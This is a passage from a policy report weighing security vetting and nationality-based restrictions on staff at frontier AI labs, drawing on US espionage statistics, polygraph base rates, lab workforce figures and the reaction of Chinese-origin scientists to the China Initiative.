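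Vetting can achieve only so much because thieves have other routes, such as hacking and distillation. If, for illustration, employees were responsible for 40 percent of a lab's losses and vetting prevented half of those, total losses would fall by 20 percent, and by less if the thieves it stopped turned to other routes. However, dividing losses by route probably understates the importance of staff, because routes can be combined. An employee who gives a hacker a password, or tells a rival which questions to ask a model, makes an outside attack more effective.

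### How common employee theft is

Of the people accused in the AI cases described here, only Ding has been convicted. Alfozan is awaiting trial on a charge that does not involve espionage, and the claims against Li and the former Apple employees come from companies with money at stake. None of these cases shows an employee giving a frontier model's weights to a foreign government.

The true number of thefts could still be much higher, because the cases that reach court tend to involve people who left obvious traces. Ding uploaded files from a company laptop and promoted his Chinese business to an audience, and the OpenAI recorder was a physical object that security staff could find. An engineer who explains a training method over dinner leaves no comparable trace. If a rival later uses the same method, the lab may not be able to tell whether someone leaked it or the rival discovered it independently.

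Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the thefts they find. Publicity can alarm customers and investors, and a trial may expose the secrets a company wants to protect. OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 breach but did not announce it publicly, partly because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The public learned of it more than a year later. A lab that discovers a suspicious download might similarly dismiss the employee without telling the FBI.

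A single conviction is therefore weak evidence of the total number of thefts. If one theft in two led to a conviction, one conviction would suggest about two thefts, while a rate of one in 50 would suggest about 50. Nobody outside government knows the real rate. Even if it were known to be one in ten, a single conviction would be statistically compatible with anything from one theft to more than 50. These numbers neither rule out nor support Harris and Harris's claim that China has penetrated every American frontier lab.

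Investigators' choices also make the nationalities of the people charged a poor guide to the nationalities of the people who steal. If companies and the FBI look harder at employees from China or Saudi Arabia, they will find more of the thefts those employees commit and miss more of the thefts others commit. An American who takes the same files to an American start-up may be sued rather than prosecuted, or face no action at all.

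Detection bias can also lead people to overestimate the danger. An arrest with a possible foreign connection draws statements from senior officials and worldwide coverage, while a later failure to find evidence of spying gets less attention. Until a court has examined the evidence, Alfozan's case should count only as alleged secret recording. Adding it to a list of confirmed espionage would double the number of AI cases on that list.

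## Whether vetting catches spies and whether nationality predicts them

AI companies have produced too few proven cases to show whether vetting works, but the US government has vetted millions of people since the 1940s and caught some of them spying. Its records help test two claims behind the case for restrictions: that vetting would catch or deter a disloyal employee, and that nationality helps predict who might be disloyal.

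### Spies who held clearances

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, examined 209 American citizens. Of these, 186 committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which means passing or trying to pass controlled national security information to a foreign government. When they began, 134 of the 186 (72 percent) held a security clearance. Another 10 drew on a previous clearance, and 20 relied on an accomplice with access.

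The 72 percent is not a failure rate for clearances, because people without one seldom have state secrets to sell and because it leaves out the cleared people who never spied. In the 1980s, 50 people in Herbig's database began spying while they held a clearance, or about five a year. The Defense Department alone had 4.3 million cleared people in 1985, according to Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*. That is roughly one known new spy a year for every 860,000 cleared people. Vetting may have kept the number low by excluding bad risks, or very few people may want to spy, and the records are not enough to tell which.

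Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy. Most spies decide later, when they have secrets to sell and a motive such as debt, a grievance or a new attachment. More than half of those who began spying after 1990 were at least 40 years old. A check at hiring would have screened many of them years before there was anything to find, as with Ding at Google.

### What the checks missed

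Ana Montes is an exception, because she was already working for Cuba when she began her intelligence career. A fellow student in Washington recruited her in 1984, and the two women travelled to Cuba on false passports in March 1985. Cuban officers taught them to receive coded radio messages and gave them practice polygraph tests. Montes became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years until her arrest in September 2001. Her motive was sympathy for Cuba, so investigators looking for debts or sudden wealth had little to find.

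Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, left far more evidence. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and a colleague reported his spending in 1989, but he passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The CIA's problem was more a lack of will to follow up quickly than a lack of information, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, shared classified documents with online friends, apparently to impress them, until his arrest in 2023. Supervisors had twice warned him about his interest in intelligence unrelated to his job but left his access in place. Automated checks of police and credit records would not have detected the behavior his supervisors had noticed.

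Herbig and Wiskoff identified at least six people who obtained or kept clearances while spying. Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant, started spying in 1975 and passed a reinvestigation in 1978. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations. James Clark had been spying for ten years when he received a Secret clearance in 1986.

A routine check can still limit the damage a spy does, even if it doesn't identify him. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, volunteered to work for the Soviet Union in 1988. Two years later, investigators noticed his debts and revoked his access, although nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998. A count of spies caught by vetting would omit Boone, even though the check cut off his supply of secrets.

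Counterintelligence work exposes more spies than personnel checks do. According to *Be Aware*, a Military.com article on how spies are caught, about half of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage were exposed by a defector or a US source inside the foreign intelligence service they worked for. An AI company has no such sources and can get their information only if the government shares it. This is a better argument for government help than for requiring clearances.

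### Warning signs and continuous vetting

Investigators look for problems that many spies have had. Among the 150 spies in Herbig and Wiskoff's study, 80 percent showed at least one problem listed in the government's clearance guidelines. Debts had made 39 percent willing to sell information, 27 percent used illegal drugs, and 27 percent had been through a personal crisis such as a divorce in the months before they began spying. But these problems are also common among people who never spy, and Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that the problems alone cannot predict espionage.

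They recommended moving effort from first-time checks to monitoring people already approved. The Defense Department was then developing an automated system to search criminal, credit and travel records, an early form of today's continuous vetting. Tests suggested it would find serious problems sooner than a reinvestigation every five years, including some that would otherwise be missed because the person had already left. This is good evidence that the method finds debts and arrests, but it is much less certain that it finds spies, because they are so rare and the best of them avoid leaving such records.

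Reports from colleagues catch some of what automated checks miss. Michael Allen, a civilian clerk at a US naval station in the Philippines, photocopied far more than his job required and boasted of knowing foreign agents. His co-workers reported him, and investigators then filmed him hiding classified papers in his clothes. But Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant who spied for East Germany, recalled that people twice walked in on him photographing documents, apologised and left.

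Monitoring can also make a desperate employee more dangerous. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, was deep in debt in 1984 and expected to lose his clearance and his job after his coming reinvestigation. He tried to solve the problem by selling secrets to the Soviet Union, but the buyers he met were undercover FBI agents. A lab that dismissed anyone who admitted to money trouble would give its staff a similar reason to hide it.

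### Two hundred loyal employees for every spy

Even an accurate test for something very rare produces mostly false alarms. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with 10,000 imaginary government employees, 10 of them spies, who all take a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions to questions. The example assumes a more accurate test than the research justifies. Examiners can use a strict setting, which flags people on weak signs of deception, or a lenient one.

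| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Loyal employees flagged for each spy found | 200 | about 20 |

On the strict setting, the test wrongly flags 16 percent of the 9,990 loyal employees, and a person who fails has only a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. The lenient setting misses eight of the ten spies. It still classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but declaring everyone loyal without testing anyone would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

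The number of mistakes depends on the accuracy of the test, the threshold for failing it, and how common spies are among the people tested, according to the National Research Council. An employer has most control over the last, because it chooses whom to test. Suppose a lab of 5,000 people has one spy. Testing everyone on the strict setting would give an 80 percent chance of catching the spy and flag about 800 loyal employees. If the lab tested only the 200 people with the most dangerous access, and the spy was one of them, it would have the same chance of catching the spy but flag only about 32 loyal employees. The Energy Department narrowed its polygraph screening in this way, from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

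Background checks have the same difficulty, though nobody has measured their error rate as carefully. Debts made 39 percent of known spies willing to sell secrets. If, for illustration, 10 percent of loyal employees have equally serious debts, then a search for debt among 10,000 people, including 10 spies, would pick out about four spies and 1,000 loyal employees, or 250 loyal employees for each spy.

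What happens to the people a check flags therefore matters a great deal. Doctors can use an imperfect screening test because a better one is often available for patients who test positive. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph and advised using a failed test only to start an investigation, never as grounds for action against the employee. Background investigators can do somewhat better, since they can ask how a person ran up a debt and check the answer. Mass screening makes sense if each alert leads to a quick and fair inquiry. A lab that dismissed everyone flagged would do itself great harm, and the clearance rule that officials must resolve doubts in favour of national security encourages such dismissals.

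### Spies who never start

Vetting may also deter people from spying or from applying for sensitive jobs, and arrest counts don't measure this effect. Suppose ten employees would spy if there were no checks, and the checks catch a fifth of those who try. If the checks deter nobody, the employer catches two spies and misses eight. If they deter five of the ten, the employer catches one and misses four, so it is safer even though it catches fewer spies.

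The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably deters some people and leads others to confess, although it based this on field reports and indirect evidence. The effect depends on employees believing that the test works, whether or not it does. A polygraph can sometimes catch a spy it failed to deter. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, started selling secrets to Russia in 1994, even though he must have known that he would face routine polygraphs. He failed one the following year, which led to the surveillance that exposed him.

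Long-term trends do not settle whether vetting works either. The number of known spies active in a single year peaked at 35 in 1985 and then fell. But the Defense Department also halved the number of people with clearances over the next 15 years, and the Soviet Union, the main buyer of American secrets, collapsed. A lab introducing vetting could reasonably hope to deter some spying, but nobody knows how much.

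The National Research Council also warned that trusting a weak test can lead an organisation to relax its other precautions. If a lab stopped limiting downloads because all its staff had passed a government check, it could end up less secure than before.

### What the numbers say about nationality

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) is the most detailed attempt to measure spying by country of birth. Its publisher, the Cato Institute, is a libertarian think tank that favours more open immigration. Nowrasteh identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, against the government or private organisations. The count includes people who were convicted, awaiting trial or fugitives, but not hackers working from abroad or people whom companies sued but who weren't criminally charged.

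Of the 1,485 identified spies, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and the origins of 12 are unknown. The largest foreign groups came from China (184), Mexico (172), Iran (84), Taiwan (41) and Russia (35). Nowrasteh calculated that the annual chance of being an identified spy was about 1 in 2.2 million for the foreign-born and 1 in 13.1 million for the native-born, roughly a sixfold difference.

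His definition of spying is very broad. More than half of the cases, 815, involved arms export violations, and 281 of those benefited people in Mexico, probably all criminals such as drug cartel members. Nearly all of the Mexican-born "spies" were in these 281 cases, which have little to do with stealing an AI company's secrets. But excluding those cases barely changes the ratio of foreign-born to native-born spies, because many of the smugglers were born in the United States.

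Another of Nowrasteh's choices makes immigrants look safer. He divides the number of foreign-born spies by the foreign-born population plus everyone who arrived on a temporary visa, including short-term visitors. Census figures suggest that an average of about 34 million foreign-born people lived in the country during the period. Counting only them would raise the rate to roughly 1 in 1.2 million, or eleven times the native-born rate. For people born in China, who numbered about 1.3 million on average, the same method gives roughly 1 in 220,000. These rough estimates are too high if some of the spies were visitors.

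Relative risk therefore differs a great deal by country of birth, but the absolute risk is tiny for every group. A lab with 500 employees born in China would expect one identified spy among them every 440 years if they behaved like the general population. The real rate is probably higher, because a frontier lab is a much more attractive target than an average workplace. Nobody knows how much higher, but if working there made spying 100 times as likely, the lab would expect a case about every four years.

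Nationality can be judged as a screening test, like the polygraph. Even with the multiplier of 100, a lab that excluded everyone born in China would turn away about 440 people for each spy it kept out over five years, more than twice as many as the strict polygraph flags for each spy it finds. Exclusion also harms each person more than an investigation that could clear their name. Someone who thinks a single theft could decide a war might still accept that harm. Nowrasteh concludes that the danger justifies continuing to exclude suspected spies but not banning immigration from China.

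Like the AI cases, these rates partly reflect where investigators looked. In 2018 the Justice Department launched its China Initiative to find and prosecute Chinese espionage, and Nowrasteh warns that such political mandates can produce too many cases. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a law review study of the Economic Espionage Act, opens with the FBI's director describing Chinese professors, scientists and students as collectors of intelligence, and then a protest against the profiling of Asian Americans. Only a very large bias could produce an elevenfold difference, but a smaller one could exaggerate it.

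Studies of American citizens are consistent with Nowrasteh's figures. Naturalised citizens made up 17 percent of Herbig and Wiskoff's 150 spies but only 3.8 percent of the population in 2000. They made up 34 percent of the 67 people in Herbig's later study who began spying after 1990. The rest were born in the United States. A rule against foreign nationals would have stopped none of the 67, because all were citizens.

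### Pressure through family and law

Harris and Harris argue that China can force an honest employee to spy, as do the senators who want Chinese nationals kept out of the national laboratories. Past crime rates do not refute this argument. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. China could put pressure on a researcher in San Francisco through her parents in Wuhan, even if she is beyond the reach of Chinese courts.

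Coercion has rarely been a motive for the Americans caught spying. Herbig found that it played some part for seven people in the group that began spying between 1947 and 1979, and for two in each later group. It was not the main motive of anyone who began after 1979. Money and loyalty to another country or cause were far more common motives.

These figures are weaker evidence against the coercion argument than they appear. Herbig studied only American citizens, so her data leave out the Chinese nationals the argument is mostly about. She also explains that coercion declined because the Soviet bloc lost its power to threaten people's relatives behind the Iron Curtain when the Berlin Wall fell. Svetlana Tumanova, an American working in West Germany in the late 1970s, spied because the KGB threatened her family in the Soviet Union. China today has similar power over the relatives of many people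 abroad, so the decline after the Cold War gives little reason to expect coercion to be rare now.

*Espionage by the Numbers*, Fischer's analysis for the Defense Security Service of 148 American spies, found that 70 percent of those recruited by a foreign intelligence service had relatives abroad, compared with 33 percent of those who volunteered. In most cases, though, the relative played no part in the recruitment, and usually lived in or came from a friendly country. Foreign services may find it easier to meet people who travel abroad and speak their language.

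If the danger is that a hostile state can reach an employee's relatives, citizenship is a poor measure of it. China's intelligence law gives Beijing a formal claim on Chinese citizens that it lacks over Americans, but Beijing can coerce people of either nationality by threatening a parent. The questions about family that Harris and Harris propose would reveal more about this risk than citizenship does.

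### The Manhattan Project

The wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, which depended on scientists who had fled Europe, is the hardest historical case for both sides. Enrico Fermi, an Italian who became an American citizen only in 1944, was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942. That December he led the team that produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Hans Bethe, born in Germany and naturalised in 1941, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had conceived of the chain reaction, worried the project's military head, Leslie Groves, so much that Groves proposed interning him, but the Secretary of War refused.

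The project also employed Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb programme in 1941, soon began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union, and became a British subject in 1942. British security officers had a report of his communist past but approved him, and the Americans relied on that approval when he arrived with a British team in late 1943. He worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. American codebreakers exposed him by reading Soviet messages, and he confessed in 1950.

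A rule limiting the project to American citizens would have kept Fuchs out. It would also have excluded the rest of the British team and, during the project's decisive early years, Fermi. A rule excluding everyone born abroad would have removed Bethe as well. Neither rule would have stopped Theodore Hall, a young physicist, or David Greenglass, an Army machinist. Both were born in New York, and both passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

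Historians often estimate that espionage brought the first Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. Nobody knows how long the American bomb would have taken without the émigrés, but they contributed so much that excluding them could easily have delayed it by more time than Fuchs saved the Soviet Union. Better vetting would have been less damaging than excluding émigrés, since the evidence of Fuchs's politics was already in a British file.

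In one respect, the comparison makes today's labs look safer than they are. Most of the émigrés had fled the governments that the bomb was meant to defeat, and many had brought their closest relatives with them. A Chinese AI researcher in California may have left China for a better job, still have parents there and hope to return. However, Fuchs was a German who spied for the Soviet Union, so a rule barring Soviet citizens would not have kept him out.

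## How far US labs depend on foreign staff

Opponents of nationality rules argue that the United States would lose more than it would gain in security by excluding foreign researchers. They are right only if foreigners make up a large part of the labs' workforce and Americans could not soon replace them. Many of the statistics usually quoted on this are of limited use because they include American citizens, whom no rule would bar.

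### Researchers, graduates and founders

The familiar figure of 70 percent foreign-born or foreign-educated is based on only 217 leading researchers in the United States. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) selected them by combining lists of the 100 researchers who published most between 2010 and 2021, the 100 most cited, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines publications and citations. Fifty of the 217 came from China, 14 from India and 10 from the United Kingdom.

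Hardly any of today's lab employees would appear on such a list. About 74 percent of the 217 held university posts when they published this work, and by September 2022 most were late in their careers or retired. They had also had decades to become citizens, so the share a rule would exclude is probably well below 70 percent.

Younger researchers are better represented in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and classified them by the country of their first degree. Among those working at American companies and universities, 38 percent had earned that degree in China, 37 percent in the United States and 25 percent elsewhere, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. The share educated abroad fell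 from 69 percent in 2019 to 63 percent in 2022, even though the Chinese share rose.

A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China but studied at Berkeley, so classifying people by first degree would count him as American. It would also count an American who went to university in Toronto as Canadian.

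Some articles apply the 38 percent figure to a different group. Just Security's article on foreign talent gives it as the share of all researchers at leading conferences in 2024 who took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The same claim appears in *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a page labelled version 3.0 of the tracker on a website called MacroPolo Archive. But MacroPolo put China's share of all researchers at 47 percent in 2022. A fall to 38 percent by 2024 would be a sharp drop, whereas the page describes a steady rise.

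The site's other figures are no more reliable. Its front page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives China's share as 47 percent. The tracker page lists 72 percent of China-educated researchers as working in the United States, but *China AI talent analysis*, on the same site, gives the same figure for the share of those leaving China who go to the United States. The tracker page also lists only 11 percent of China-educated researchers as working in China. In MacroPolo's 2019 data, that share was 37 percent, and 11 percent was the share of researchers of all origins who worked in China. The 2022 data are therefore a safer guide than this apparent update.

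A more careful update, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still worked at American institutions, 41 of them at companies. Some will have green cards or US citizenship by now, but others will still be waiting, because annual per-country limits can delay green cards for Chinese and Indian applicants by years.

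Figures for doctoral graduates come closer to measuring legal status. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that argues for more skilled immigration, reports in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) that more than half of the people who completed STEM doctorates at American universities between 2015 and 2017 were foreign nationals. The figure records status at graduation, and many of these people have since had time to become permanent residents.

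Founders' backgrounds are better evidence about the past than about the present workforce. Immigrants founded or co-founded 66 percent of the American companies on Forbes's 2019 list of 50 promising AI companies. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) puts the share at 60 percent for the latest yearly list. *National Security AI Entrepreneur Visa* (Burke, 2024) lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as having an immigrant co-founder. A company counts even if only one of its several founders is an immigrant, and even if that person arrived as a child and became a citizen decades ago. A nationality rule adopted now would not remove such founders, but the country might have lost their companies if it had adopted one when they were students.

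### What is known about individual labs

Labs do not publish their employees' nationalities. The most useful statement comes from Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships. According to ClearanceJobs, she told a conference, apparently in late 2025, "Roughly half of our research team aren't U.S. persons." If she meant the term in its legal sense, which includes permanent residents, an export-law bar would have excluded about half of the team, and a clearance requirement would have excluded more because it would also have removed the permanent residents. If she meant citizens, a clearance requirement would have excluded about half and an export-law bar fewer.

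Mulligan's figure of half covers only researchers, not the lawyers, salespeople and many engineers the company employs outside research. It may also include researchers in offices abroad.

Between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, the US government approved 219 people for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, to work at Anthropic (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). That equals about 4 percent of the company's workforce of about 5,300 on 30 September 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*). The count leaves out people on other visas, such as the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, and foreign staff at offices abroad. It may also include people who have since left or received a green card.

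A lab can have a low share of foreign employees overall but a high share among its researchers. For example, if a lab had 5,000 employees and the only foreign persons were 500 of its 1,000 researchers, they would make up 10 percent of the company, but an export-law bar would remove half of the people who develop its models.

The table sets the main figures side by side.

| Source | Share | Whom it describes | What counts as foreign | US citizens among the "foreign"? |
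|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 70% | 217 leading researchers in the US, as of 2022 | Birth or education abroad | Yes |
| VnExpress, from MacroPolo's data | 63% | Conference authors at US institutions, 2022 | First degree from abroad | Yes |
| IFP | More than 50% | US doctoral graduates in science and engineering, 2015–2017 | Foreign nationality at graduation | No, though some may have become citizens since |
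| Kraus | 60% | US companies on Forbes' 2025 list | At least one immigrant co-founder | Yes |
| ClearanceJobs, quoting Mulligan | About 50% | OpenAI's research team, around late 2025 | Not a "U.S. person" | No |
| Rahman and EconoTimes | About 4% | Anthropic's whole workforce, 2026 | H-1B approval since fiscal year 2021 | Perhaps a few who have since become citizens |

Of these figures, only Mulligan's describes both the right people and roughly the right legal category. It is a round number from one company, given on a stage, but other evidence also suggests that foreign staff are concentrated in research. The 11 researchers Meta named in June 2025 as the first to join its Superintelligence Lab were all immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (The Star, 2025), a republished New York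 Times story. Some of the 11 may have been citizens or permanent residents, so the list does not show how many Meta would have lost under a particular rule.

The labs say they need foreign recruits. In its share offering documents, Anthropic called talent "one of our most important advantages" and warned that changes to immigration policy could make it harder to hire and keep qualified people (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). In a 2023 letter to immigration officials, the company blamed its difficulty in hiring AI experts on the limits of the H-1B system and a "domestic shortage of qualified STEM workers". Employers benefit from a larger pool of candidates, so they have an interest in describing shortages. But saving on wages is not a plausible motive for recruiting the top researchers abroad, since Kraus reports pay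 packages above $100 million and one offer to an Australian that could have been worth more than $1 billion over six years.

Immigration policy also affects how many employees a nationality rule would cover. Rahman reports that the administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a labour certification programme that many employees must go through to get a green card. A researcher whose application stalls remains a foreign person for longer. If the suspension spread to the frontier labs, an export-law bar would exclude more of their staff every year, even if the labs hired no more foreigners.

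### Offices abroad

A lab that cannot bring a researcher to California may hire her in London or Toronto instead. Kraus warns that immigration restrictions can push multinational companies to buy firms overseas and recruit outside the United States. A visa limit would therefore move some of the work abroad. The lab would keep the researcher, but the United States would lose her taxes and the chance that she later starts a company there. American investigators would also find it harder to check her background or look into a suspected leak.

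Moving foreign staff abroad would not get around a bar on their access to the models. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, for example, covered foreign persons "wherever located". If such a rule were permanent, a foreign office could still sell products or do research on older models, but it could help build new ones only if the Commerce Department granted licences or the lab sent Americans to do the work.

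Google DeepMind would have the most to lose, because it is based in London. Requiring all its researchers to hold US clearances would exclude almost everyone there except US citizens. Google could move its most sensitive projects to California, but many researchers with families in Britain would probably not follow, and those who did would still be foreign persons unless they obtained green cards.

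### Hiring citizens instead

After the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026, Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argued for hiring American citizens.

There are good reasons to consider staffing AI labs only with US citizens. Citizens can apply for clearances and need no export licence, so an employer can move them between projects without asking the government. The number of people needed also looks manageable, since a frontier lab employs a few thousand people in a country of more than 300 million. Defence contractors have long staffed secret projects with Americans, and the labs are rich enough to outbid almost any other employer for American graduates.

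However, a lab could not simply adopt a citizens-only hiring policy. US law generally bars employers from preferring citizens over recent permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab could stop sponsoring visas, but it would still have to consider many green-card holders.

The supply of qualified Americans varies by job. IFP cites research that found the clearest evidence of a lasting shortage among computer and information research scientists. Between 2015 and 2019, their number grew by 73 percent and their average pay by 27 percent, about four times as fast as pay nationally. The evidence was weaker for other technical jobs, such as software development. These figures predate ChatGPT, and rising pay may also be drawing more Americans into the field. Still, they suggest that a lab could find citizens for its software,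 security and data-centre jobs much sooner than for its research team.

MacroPolo's conference data give a rough idea of the gap in research. In 2022, American institutions employed 42 percent of the top-tier researchers in the sample, but only 18 percent of the sample had first degrees from American universities. These American-educated researchers filled 37 percent of the posts at American institutions, and would have filled only about 43 percent if all of them had worked in the United States. Many good researchers never publish at such conferences, so these figures do not measure the labs' own needs. China had a far larger domestic pool, since its universities had educated 47 percent of the sample.

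One lab could still hire mainly citizens by recruiting them from its competitors, but the labs could not all do this at once. Suppose five labs each needed to replace 500 foreign researchers, and American universities produced 1,000 suitable doctoral graduates a year, 400 of them citizens. Even if the labs hired all 400 citizens every year, they would need more than six years to fill the 2,500 jobs, and none of those graduates would be left for universities, start-ups or chip companies. These numbers are illustrative, and labs also hire people without doctorates, but an industry-wide rule would be much harder to meet than one company's experience might suggest.

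Averages also don't show differences in ability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants strict security, expects a national AI project to depend on a core team of a few hundred researchers. If half of the top candidates are foreign, a project that wants 300 citizens must go down to about the 600th candidate. The harm depends on how much better the highest-ranked candidates are than the rest. If a few of them supply most of the new ideas, losing half of them could do serious damage even if the project fills every position. The labs' pay offers suggest that they believe the differences are large, although companies bidding against each other can overestimate what a top researcher is worth.

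Foreign-born researchers also contributed to past breakthroughs. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had eight authors, six of whom were born outside the United States, Kraus notes. No one can say how soon an all-American team would have found the same design. A year's delay would have mattered little in 2017 but would matter much more if Chinese models were only months behind.

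Training more Americans would eventually enlarge the pool of citizens whom labs could hire. Sheehan and Zhuang recommend investing in American high schools as well as attracting foreign researchers. But a student who starts university in 2026 would finish a four-year degree in 2030 and a five-year doctorate in 2035. Physicists and mathematicians who are already trained could move into AI research perhaps within a year or two, and labs have long recruited them. They are the most realistic near-term source of researchers who are citizens, though many of them are foreign too.

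Kraus describes a choice between American leadership in AI and a larger share of AI jobs for native-born Americans. Supporters of hiring citizens would reply that a lead is worth little if employees leak the secrets behind it. This argument is strongest for a small project whose secrets would be very valuable to a foreign state, because the project needs few people and can offer them almost anything. It is much weaker for a whole research division, where replacing half the staff would probably take years.

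### When AI does more of the work

A newer objection is that these headcount comparisons are becoming obsolete. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. If a few hundred people can direct many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), a lab might manage with the US citizens it already employs.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Engineers were submitting 5.1 times as many code changes per person as in December 2025. An hour of an agent's work is not necessarily worth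 an hour of a person's, so the 19-to-one ratio does not mean that AI did 95 percent of the research. The number of code changes is also an imperfect measure of progress.

The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters went on to add much more code, and the company later deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. But engineers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the most productive may have been the quickest to adopt agents.

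Junior people also make up a smaller share of Anthropic's new technical staff, down from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026. In April 2026 about a third of its machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Yet the company had tripled in size over the preceding year, and its technical staff was still growing. So far, then, AI has made each employee more productive without reducing Anthropic's demand for staff.

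People remain the main limit on what AI agents can do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that most delays in employees' sessions with Claude occur while an agent waits for a human to respond. In response, managers now give more weight to independence and judgement when hiring, and less to specialist technical knowledge.

How much a lab would lose with its foreign researchers depends on how long AI agents need people to check and direct them. If half of the research team had to leave while all progress depended on this supervision, output could fall by half, however many agents the lab could run. If agents could do 80 percent of the work unsupervised, the same loss of staff might reduce output by only 10 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but Anthropic's experience in 2026 was closer to the first case.

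Automation also makes it both easier and harder for labs to staff themselves with citizens. A lab that needs fewer beginners has fewer posts to fill, though many of the lost posts could have gone to recent American graduates. Beginners also become the experienced researchers who supervise agents well, so if every lab cuts junior hiring, fewer Americans will have the experience to replace senior foreign colleagues in five or ten years.

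Access to internal models matters more than it used to. A researcher whom the government bars from those models stays employed but loses the agents that do much of her work. In 2023 she could have written code and run experiments without them. At a lab where agents work many times as many hours as people do, losing access would make her far less productive than her colleagues, and the lab might have little reason to keep her.

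The same change increases the harm that one disloyal employee could do. A person with access to a powerful internal model can ask it to explain training methods that colleagues developed, or to search large amounts of code for the most valuable parts. As research teams come to rely on fewer people with more powerful tools, a lab has more reason to vet each of them closely, but it also loses more if it turns one away because of nationality.

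## Whether restrictions would drive researchers away and help rivals

A lab would lose the people a nationality rule excludes. Opponents argue that restrictions also put off researchers who could legally stay, that many of these people end up helping America's rivals, and that the total loss outweighs the gain in security. Nobody has tested these claims at an AI lab. The closest evidence comes from universities, where federal investigators began scrutinizing scientists with Chinese ties in 2018 and researchers have since measured how those scientists and their colleagues reacted.

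### How scientists of Chinese origin reacted

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin over matters such as failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions on grant applications. Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lost his laboratory and research group after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all charges against him a year later.

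Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, count about 150 academics whom the US government openly investigated and two dozen whom it prosecuted. In their survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying again. One respondent, a US citizen, had quit his university job over what he saw as an anti-Chinese atmosphere.

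The survey probably overstates the effect. It reached respondents through an association that scientists founded in response to Chen's case, and people who felt threatened had more reason to answer. Respondents who felt unsafe also cited anti-Asian violence almost as often as government investigations. Many who think about leaving may never do so, and Xie and colleagues themselves describe the number who have returned to China as very small relative to the number who stay.

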